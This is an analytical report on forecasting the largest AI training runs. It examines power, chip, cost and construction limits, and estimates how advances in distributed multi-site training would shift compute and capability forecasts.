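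Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit on training runs, followed by chips, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. At the top of the report's ranges for power, one site could support a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a network of sites 2 × 10³⁰. Joining the sites would then raise the power limit nearly sevenfold, but the largest run would only triple, because the report's central estimate for chips allows 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

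A forecast can change a great deal depending on which constraint the forecaster treats as binding. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted a slowdown because a run on 2.5 million GPUs would need 2.5 gigawatts, far more than any data centre then had. After a commenter argued that developers had already solved training across multiple sites, the author lowered the probability of a slowdown from 33% to 15%.

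### Power at one site

Colossus 2 has already reached the lower part of the 1-to-5-gigawatt range, but the upper part is less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned, with 2,263 megawatts for computing equipment by the second quarter of 2028, or about 3 gigawatts with the usual overheads. The next largest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, should reach 1,925 megawatts. These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

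In 2024, the case for a 5-gigawatt site rested partly on reports of a single campus called Stargate. Stargate has since become a group of sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists Abilene in Texas and six more US locations under construction, with a projected total of over 9 gigawatts by 2029. Their combined power will probably exceed that of the rumoured campus, but a single training run can't use all of it unless the sites are linked.

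For many sites together, the 2024 forecast now looks too low. It expected about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. The best-supplied company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run:

30 gigawatts × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 gigawatts.

The world already had about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025. In a later forecast, Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, consider more than 50 gigawatts plausible in the United States alone by 2030. With the same shares, a single training run could then draw 13 gigawatts.

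That forecast puts the largest run of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts. It divides the growth of training compute by the growth of everything that saves power:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length).

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power demand grows 2.8-fold, within the published range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold. Epoch AI and EPRI project this demand but do not model whether suppliers can meet it.

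Even the low end of 4 gigawatts is more than Fairwater Wisconsin will have in 2028. The largest runs still might not need several sites, because Epoch AI's list leaves out projects on which construction has not started. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt site in two years or less, so a company could begin a larger site in 2028 and still use it in 2030.

Recent growth also shows little sign of a ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The difference implies an efficiency gain of about 40% a year, which matches the figure for leading chips. That pace would be hard to sustain, though. Another 18 months of it would take the power record above 4 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, nearly twice what Fairwater Wisconsin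 is expected to have by then.

### Chips, and who has them

The largest site holds only a small share of the world's AI chips. In September 2025, by Epoch AI's count, it had 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 1.9% of the 16 million that manufacturers had sold. By December, the largest site had 470,000 of about 20 million, or 2.4%. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, Colossus 2 will hold about 2.5% of it at the end of the year. Even together, the largest sites hold a minority. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100e at 13 large American sites in late 2025, roughly a sixth of the total delivered by then.

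Most of the chips outside the largest site belong to competitors or do other work, so joining sites could multiply the largest run by much less than the factor of 40 that these shares suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, spread over data centres totalling 1.9 gigawatts. Fairwater Atlanta, the largest site OpenAI was using, had 370,000 H100e and also served Microsoft. OpenAI's total was therefore 4.6 times the capacity of that site.

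Even that comparison overstates what a single run could gain. Epoch AI and EPRI report that AI power use is split about equally between training, experiments and answering users. If OpenAI's chips were split the same way, it would have about 570,000 H100e for training, only 1.5 times what Fairwater Atlanta held. Unless OpenAI had cut back its other work, its chip supply would have limited a run across linked sites almost as tightly as available power limited a run at one site.

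The gap could widen, because OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, a third would be 4 gigawatts, somewhat more than the largest planned site. At the 80% assumed in the 2024 report, it would be 9.6 gigawatts, or three such sites. The gain from linking sites therefore depends on how much of its hardware a company is willing to take away from customers and researchers.

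World production may eventually hold the leaders back. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's stock threefold, so the leaders have grown partly by taking a larger share. Epoch AI works through a case in which two companies start with 20% of the total and keep to these rates:

years to double their share = ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4.

In just under five years they would have 80%, with little left to take. To keep growing fourfold after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

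A 10-gigawatt run would need about 10 million H100e, half of all those sold by the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027, with the two or three largest users holding 15% to 20% each. The forecast assumed growth of 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million in March 2025, which implies 19 million at the end of that year, close to the roughly 20 million actually sold by then. If the rest of the forecast holds, a leading company will have enough chips for the 10-gigawatt run in 2027, but the run would use at least half of them.

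### Money and construction time

The buildings and chips for 10 gigawatts would cost about $240 billion at the prices in the earlier design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI rents most of its chips and would not pay for their whole working life at once.

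| Input | Needed for the 10-gigawatt run | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10 GW | 1.6 GW at Colossus 2, about 3 GW planned for 2028 |
| Chips | 10 million H100e | 1.7 million used by OpenAI, 20 million sold worldwide (end of 2025) |
| Money | $240 billion to buy | $50 billion spent by OpenAI on computing in 2026 |

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing or new investors. But according to an August case study of Anthropic, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. It is more likely to limit growth later, since another tenfold increase would take spending to about a tenth of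 world output.

Construction time limits how quickly compute can grow. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a new data centre, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to the lead time.

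Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see results before they pay for the next step. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion of hardware, and the value of that hardware was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have taken it to $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, the article's best guess is 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would delay this by only about two years, so the later date depends on delays accumulating from one round of investment to the next. The article also mentions eight months per tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible alternative.

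So far, growth has not slowed in this way. OpenAI's planned spending tripled in 2026, faster than the article's starting trend. The article's forecast was that Meta's Hyperion site would be complete in 2029 or 2030, but the latest ranking gives a completion date of 2028. Chip factories are a stronger reason to expect a slowdown, because they take longer to build than data centres and every developer depends on them.

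### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

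Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If training and experiments keep their shares of a company's research compute, then in the long run

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute.

The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. For OpenAI, the constant of proportionality is close to one because its research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

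Training compute on its own has a weaker effect. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies it by

10^0.454 ≈ 2.8.

On the trend up to 2025, a gain of that size took 10 to 11 months. This figure is more relevant for a larger run that leaves a company's experiments unchanged, but it comes from only two model families, and for Qwen the team inferred time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

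The team used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When the team allowed for the levelling off, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

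The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change it much more. The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. The delays would not apply if one occurred.

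### Models in which AI does the research

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI systems might take over AI research, allows for this possibility. It also multiplies training compute by software efficiency, but in the model the work of improving software shifts from people to AI systems. Compute then matters for final training runs, for experiments and for running the automated researchers.

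A 2026 calculation with a modified version of the model estimates how much the speed of AI progress depends on compute. It compares two companies that stop adding hardware when they reach the same level of capability. One also loses 90% of its research compute, taken proportionally from all three uses. In the median case, that company takes about six times as long as the other to reach the next milestone, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

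The company's progress at first slows tenfold, because it adds to its effective training compute at a tenth of the former rate. The rate then partly recovers, because software improvements make each new operation count for more and research output falls by less than the number of chips. Progress still slows by a much larger factor than research output falls, because the company has to make up for missing hardware with better software, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

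In the calculation, a company has fewer chips for everything it does. Linking sites adds no chips and helps only with runs too large for one site, so the calculation doesn't show that linking ten equal sites would speed up progress sixfold. Linking would have a comparable effect only if limited power at its sites had stopped the company from installing most of the chips it could otherwise buy.

The effect of a halt in compute growth also depends on when it happens. With one set of parameters, the AI Futures Model forecasts that AI will automate coding in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves only to 2031, because most of the necessary compute is already in place by then.

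METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Agreement between the two models would be weak confirmation, since the simpler model is based on the other.

Epoch AI's GATE model also includes the economy. Its investors decide how much to spend on compute based on what AI will earn them. The model implies that it would be best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI's article on lead times calls this prediction dubious, because real investors don't know what the returns will be and would have to wait years for factories and power plants to be built.

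### Why training compute may be a poor guide

The final training run uses only part of a developer's research compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth in one version of their model, citing a finding that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. The even split reported by Epoch AI and EPRI would put the share at half, though their "training" category may cover more than final runs. If a tenth is right, a company could make its largest run five times bigger by moving compute from experiments, without buying more chips. A run that grew so suddenly might not fit on one site. But the company would then run fewer experiments to find better algorithms, and those experiments could have run at separate sites without fast links.

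A new model also doesn't have to use more training compute than its predecessor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with half the compute of its year-old predecessor would still have 1.75 times as much effective compute. Outsiders can also no longer follow the trend in training compute closely, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

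If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, they contribute almost equally to the growth in effective compute. But the estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold a year. Near the top of that range, algorithms would account for most of the progress, and a limit on the size of training runs would matter much less.

Developing better algorithms may require large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies whether it does as a central question in the debate over rapid self-improvement. Researchers can make progress without bigger runs if results from small models reliably carry over to large ones. But if the benefits of the most important ideas appear only at large scale, a shortage of compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the largest run a company can assemble matters more than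 that run's share of the research budget suggests.

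## What each possible breakthrough would do to the forecasts

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, an advance that makes one run g times larger is worth

years of growth = ln g / ln 5.

| Gain in training compute | Growth it is worth |
|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 7 weeks |
| 1.5-fold | 3 months |
| 2-fold | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years |

Fivefold annual growth is the top of the range that Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects through 2030. If growth were fourfold a year, the tenfold gain would equal 1.7 years of growth.

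These figures are upper bounds on a one-time shift, because training across sites only combines existing chips. Once a run uses all of a company's chips, it can grow only as fast as the company's chip supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year if it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027. With chips becoming about 40% more efficient each year, computing power would grow 3.5-fold a year, which is less than fivefold.

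Linked sites could still keep training compute growing at its current rate for a while if runs stopped getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped rising, fivefold annual growth would fall to 5^(2/3), or 2.9-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run by a further factor of 1.7 each year, for instance by spreading runs over more clusters.

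At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 1.5 times as many chips for training as its largest site held, assuming it split its chips between training and other uses as the industry does. The extra chips would cover the difference for nine months. If OpenAI put 80% of all its chips into one run, it would be using 3.7 times as many as the site held, enough to cover the difference for about two and a half years.

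The effect on capability is even smaller. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute was worth only 10 to 11 months of progress in time horizon.

The closest forecasting question, Metaculus' *Maximum compute used in AI training* (2021), covers the size of the largest run but not the number of sites it uses, and closed in March 2025. The shifts and thresholds below are therefore rough estimates calculated from published results, not published forecasts.

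### How much the forecasts already assume

Much of the gain from linking sites may already be in the forecasts. The 2024 report by Epoch AI projects a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which needs about 6 gigawatts, slightly more than the report expects at any one campus. (A 5-gigawatt campus could just manage it in a run of more than 300 days.) The report also checks whether distance would get in the way. It imagines American data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, where each exchange takes two trips round the loop, or 110 milliseconds. In 300 days there is time for

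300 days / 110 milliseconds ≈ 240 million updates.

With 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times as large as the projected run. Bandwidth is a tighter limit, but the links that the report projects by 2030 would still support a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A successful run of this kind would confirm the forecast and give little reason to raise it.

Epoch AI's later article on a 10-gigawatt run openly relies on linked sites. It concludes that power is "unlikely to significantly slow AI scaling" because splitting a run is easier than most people think. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a need for 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial facility uses, but says only that companies may turn to training across several locations.

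AI 2027's scenario depends much less on linked sites than its total power might lead readers to expect. It gives the leading company about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, but assigns only about 20% of the company's compute to training runs. That is around 2 gigawatts, which would fit into the 3-gigawatt site Microsoft plans for 2028. Another 35% goes to research experiments and 20% to synthetic data, and both can run at separate sites.

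If training across distant sites failed, the largest run would have to fit at one site. Suppose that no site exceeded 3 gigawatts in 2030. By using several sites, the best-supplied American company could have put about 8 gigawatts into one run according to the 2024 estimate, or 13 according to the later estimate of American capacity. Confining the run to one site would shrink it by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3, a loss of 0.6 to 0.9 years of growth. The loss would be smaller if somebody built a larger site. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, claims that its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming can expand to 10 gigawatts.

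If distributed training fails, training compute could also grow more slowly each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase a year. If training runs could not spread over several sites or last longer, training compute would grow only about threefold a year. A tenfold increase would take 2.1 years instead of 1.4.

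Capability would slow less than training compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiments also need compute, and their estimates for OpenAI imply roughly

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × growth of training compute + 0.55 × growth of experimental compute,

with growth measured in logarithms. Even if training runs stopped growing altogether, a little over half of the growth in time horizon would remain, as long as researchers could still find better algorithms without larger runs, which is uncertain.

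Forecasters mostly expect distributed training to work, so success would change their forecasts little, while failure would lower them. Complete failure looks unlikely after Google's runs across data centres and NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres. Partial failure is easier to imagine, because the 23-site design needs batches of about a billion tokens and nobody has reported a run with batches that large.

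### Advances that could enlarge the largest run

Training hundreds of replicas with almost no penalty would let a company use all its sites without fast links between them. The evidence is far from showing that this is possible. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, two replicas had no measurable penalty at 10 billion parameters, but eight needed about 25% more compute at 2.4 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares eight replicas with data-parallel training on a dense model of 9 billion parameters. The two methods had similar benchmark scores, but such scores are too noisy to reveal a moderate penalty.

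A convincing demonstration would train at least 100 replicas of a model with at least 100 billion parameters, using no more than 5% extra compute. By the earlier conversion, 5% of compute corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.2%. The comparison run would need careful tuning, because changing the learning rate and batch size at 10 billion parameters changed the loss by 0.8%.

At the end of 2025, pooling OpenAI's training chips would have multiplied the compute available for a single run by 1.5, equal to three months of growth. Pooling 80% of all its chips would have multiplied it by 3.7, equal to about ten months. But connecting sites with fibre gives the same gain for around 1% of the cost of the buildings and chips. Better replica training therefore adds almost nothing for a company that already has fibre, though it brings the gain forward for one that would otherwise wait years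 for a fibre route or that rents chips at sites with ordinary connections. Overall, it would probably move forecasts for the largest run forward by less than three months.

Larger useful batches would help even a company that never links its sites. The 10-gigawatt design uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which is the estimated critical batch size for that run. By the standard formula, training at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of tokens. If a better optimiser raised the critical size tenfold, the same batches would take only 1.1 times the minimum. That is a saving of

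2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.8-fold,

or about four and a half months of growth.

A much smaller run could test this. For 10 trillion tokens, the Cerebras law gives a critical batch size of about 100 million tokens, so training with batches of that size should take twice the minimum number of tokens. If a controlled comparison found that it took only 10% more than the minimum, the critical size would be ten times larger than the law predicts. Khona and colleagues have reported stable training with Muon at a batch size of 100 million tokens, but they did not measure how many extra tokens it needed.

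Batch size also determines when extra chips stop helping. With batches of 25 million tokens, dense runs on H100s would start to lose efficiency at around 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, they would reach that limit in about 2030. The limit rises with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times larger would raise it 100-fold and delay reaching it by 2.9 years. This would postpone a slowdown and leave forecasts for earlier years unchanged. A shortage of chips or money may well stop the growth before runs reach the limit.

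Fault tolerance has the most impressive reported gain. In the simulation of 2.4 million chips in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, splitting one elastic group into 16 replicas raised goodput from 40% to 86%. That is 2.15 times as much useful work, worth nearly half a year of growth. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, however, goodput for the 10-gigawatt design would rise from 69% to 96%, worth two and a half months. A replica penalty of 25% would cancel seven weeks of that gain.

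The breakthrough here would be a run of at least a month on a million real chips, with goodput above 90% and a loss in line with the developer's smaller runs. Google's physical experiments used roughly a thousand chips, and Meta's test on about 98,000 was short. Like success in linking sites, such a result would mainly remove a reason to lower existing forecasts. Epoch AI estimates training compute from chip counts by assuming 30% to 40% utilisation, and makes no separate deduction for failures that become more frequent as clusters grow. If large clusters lost half their time to failures, those forecasts would be too high.

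The value of mixing old and new chips depends on how much of a company's computing power is old. If that power grows k-fold a year, the chips from the past year make up (k − 1)/k of it. Adding all the older ones to a run multiplies its size by

k / (k − 1).

Threefold growth gives a factor of 1.5, worth three months, and fourfold growth gives 1.33, worth about two. Old chips matter less when growth is fast. Companies also already use old chips to answer customers' requests and run experiments, and this calculation leaves out what companies would lose by taking them off that work.

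In Google's test with two types of TPU chip, the replicas differed only modestly in speed. A breakthrough would be training a model of at least 100 billion parameters on three generations of chips with a fourfold difference in speed, while getting 90% of the chips' combined speed without a higher loss.

A related experiment in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* shows what temporarily spare chips could add. Four permanent replicas trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, and extra replicas joined them for half of the compute, while spare chips were available. All the runs used the same total compute.

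| Extra replicas | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time, data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Data parallelism lost time copying the model to each new replica and adding up gradients over long distances, so it gained nothing until the number of replicas had more than doubled. Test scores were about the same with both methods. The times for Decoupled DiLoCo seem almost too good, because they include no overhead from replicas joining and leaving. With 12 extra replicas, half of the work runs four times as fast, so the ideal time is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the other rows match the same formula. A real fleet would probably do somewhat worse.

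Adding up the highest figures for pooled chips, larger batches and fault tolerance gives 1.7 years. A single run is unlikely to gain that much, because the figures describe different situations. The figure for pooled chips describes OpenAI in 2025, when its clusters were too small to lose half their time to failures, and the figure for batches describes a 10-gigawatt run. Mixing old and new chips adds little to the total, since pooling a company's whole fleet already includes the old ones.

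### Advances that would bring in more actors

Training large models over home connections would change who can build them long before it improved the best ones. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Covenant-72B is 4.3 years behind on that measure.

Epoch AI estimates how far existing methods could take such runs. INTELLECT-1 sent eight-bit numbers after every 100 updates. With four-bit numbers and only a quarter of the entries, the same links could serve a model eight times larger, which under the Chinchilla rule means 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchanges with computing would allow a model twice as large again, for another factor of four. Together these steps give

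6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

close to GPT-4's training compute. Covenant-72B came near the first step in size, with 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. But it trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times the compute. The links could handle the larger model, and what the project lacked was participants.

Both of those runs used data-centre servers. A breakthrough for home users would be training a model of at least 300 billion parameters on machines that each have one 24-gigabyte GPU and upload at 60 megabits per second, using at most 1.5 times the compute of a single-site run. By the 16-byte rule, one copy of that model would fill 200 such GPUs. Each piece of text would make nearly 400 trips between machines per update. At 50 milliseconds a trip, these would take about 20 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds in Pluralis-8B, so every machine would need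 a lot of other work to avoid sitting idle.

Ege Erdil told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the methods but doubts that anyone can gather enough machines. The 2026 runs fit Epoch AI's view better. A success at 300 billion parameters would settle only the disagreement about methods, so its effect on the largest run would be close to zero. At the utilisation that Pluralis-8B reached, matching Grok 4's compute in 100 days would take about 670,000 GPUs as fast as an L40S, and Pluralis-8B had about 60 contributors connected at a time.

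A way to verify strangers' work using little compute would help projects that pool machines from many owners. Without one, a cautious project can give the same task to two owners and compare the answers, which halves its useful compute. Replacing that duplication with a check that uses nearly no compute would double the useful compute, an increase that takes frontier training runs five months. Leading companies would gain nothing, since they use machines they control or rent under contract.

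To count as a breakthrough, a check should use less than 5% as much compute as the work it checks, allow for small differences between GPU types, and catch a deliberate change that affects only rare inputs. INTELLECT-2's check used little enough compute, but it covered only reinforcement learning attempts. Covenant-72B's tests covered pretraining but could miss a subtle attack. Epoch AI expects that trust problems will not ultimately stop large runs, so its growth estimates already allow for some progress on them.

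Better replica training might add more serious competitors than either of these. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even when they combine several sites. Ordinary multi-site training doesn't add companies to that list. But if replicas could train well over rented connections, ten smaller cloud companies with 50,000 H100 equivalents each could pool 500,000, compared with 370,000 at OpenAI's largest site at the end of 2025.

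Such a coalition would also be harder to notice. Heim and Pilz expect governments to keep track partly because linking many small sites takes large fibre projects, which are easy to see. Low-communication training would remove that sign, though records of chip purchases would remain. Transformer adds that a shift to reinforcement learning may also reduce the need for big sites and fibre projects, though Erdil cautions that researchers understand this kind of training less well.

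### If training came to need more communication

Epoch AI warns about a surprise in the other direction, a training method that needs too much communication to run across sites. A method that trained best with frequent updates on small batches would have this problem, because the 23-site design fails with batches of 63 million tokens whatever its bandwidth.

Suppose somebody found a way to reach the same quality with half the compute, but only on one site. A company that could make its runs 1.5 times larger by linking sites would do better to switch to the new method. Its best model would gain 2/1.5 = 1.33-fold in effective compute, or about two months of growth. After that, power at one site would limit its runs, and growth could fall towards the threefold rate estimated above. A company that could use 3.7 times as many chips by linking sites would keep the old method, at least for its largest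 run.

Internet projects would have no such choice. If they grew 20-fold a year and the frontier grew fivefold, a method that doubled the frontier's efficiency but didn't help them would delay their catching up by another six months.

Such a method would go against the recent trend towards reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

The table collects the estimates. A shift of "none" refers only to the largest run.

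| Advance | Result that would count | Estimated shift of the largest run | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no replica penalty | 100 replicas, 100 billion parameters, at most 5% more compute | Up to 0.8 years, probably under 0.25 | Less need for fibre, possible coalitions |
| Larger useful batches | 10 trillion tokens in batches of 100 million, with 10% extra tokens | Up to 0.4 years | Less wasted compute, and a later slowdown after 2030 |
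| Fault tolerance | A month on a million real chips, goodput above 90% | 0.2 to 0.5 years, less any replica penalty | Mostly protects existing forecasts |
| Mixing old and new chips | Three generations, fourfold speed differences, 90% of combined speed | Up to 0.25 years | Larger runs from the same fleet |
| Training over home links | 300 billion parameters on single 24 GB GPUs | None | More actors, still far behind |
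| Cheap proof of correct work | Costs under 5%, catches deliberate small changes | None | Larger pooled runs |
| A method that needs one site | Half the compute for the same quality | About 0.2 years forward, then slower growth | Advantage for the largest campuses |
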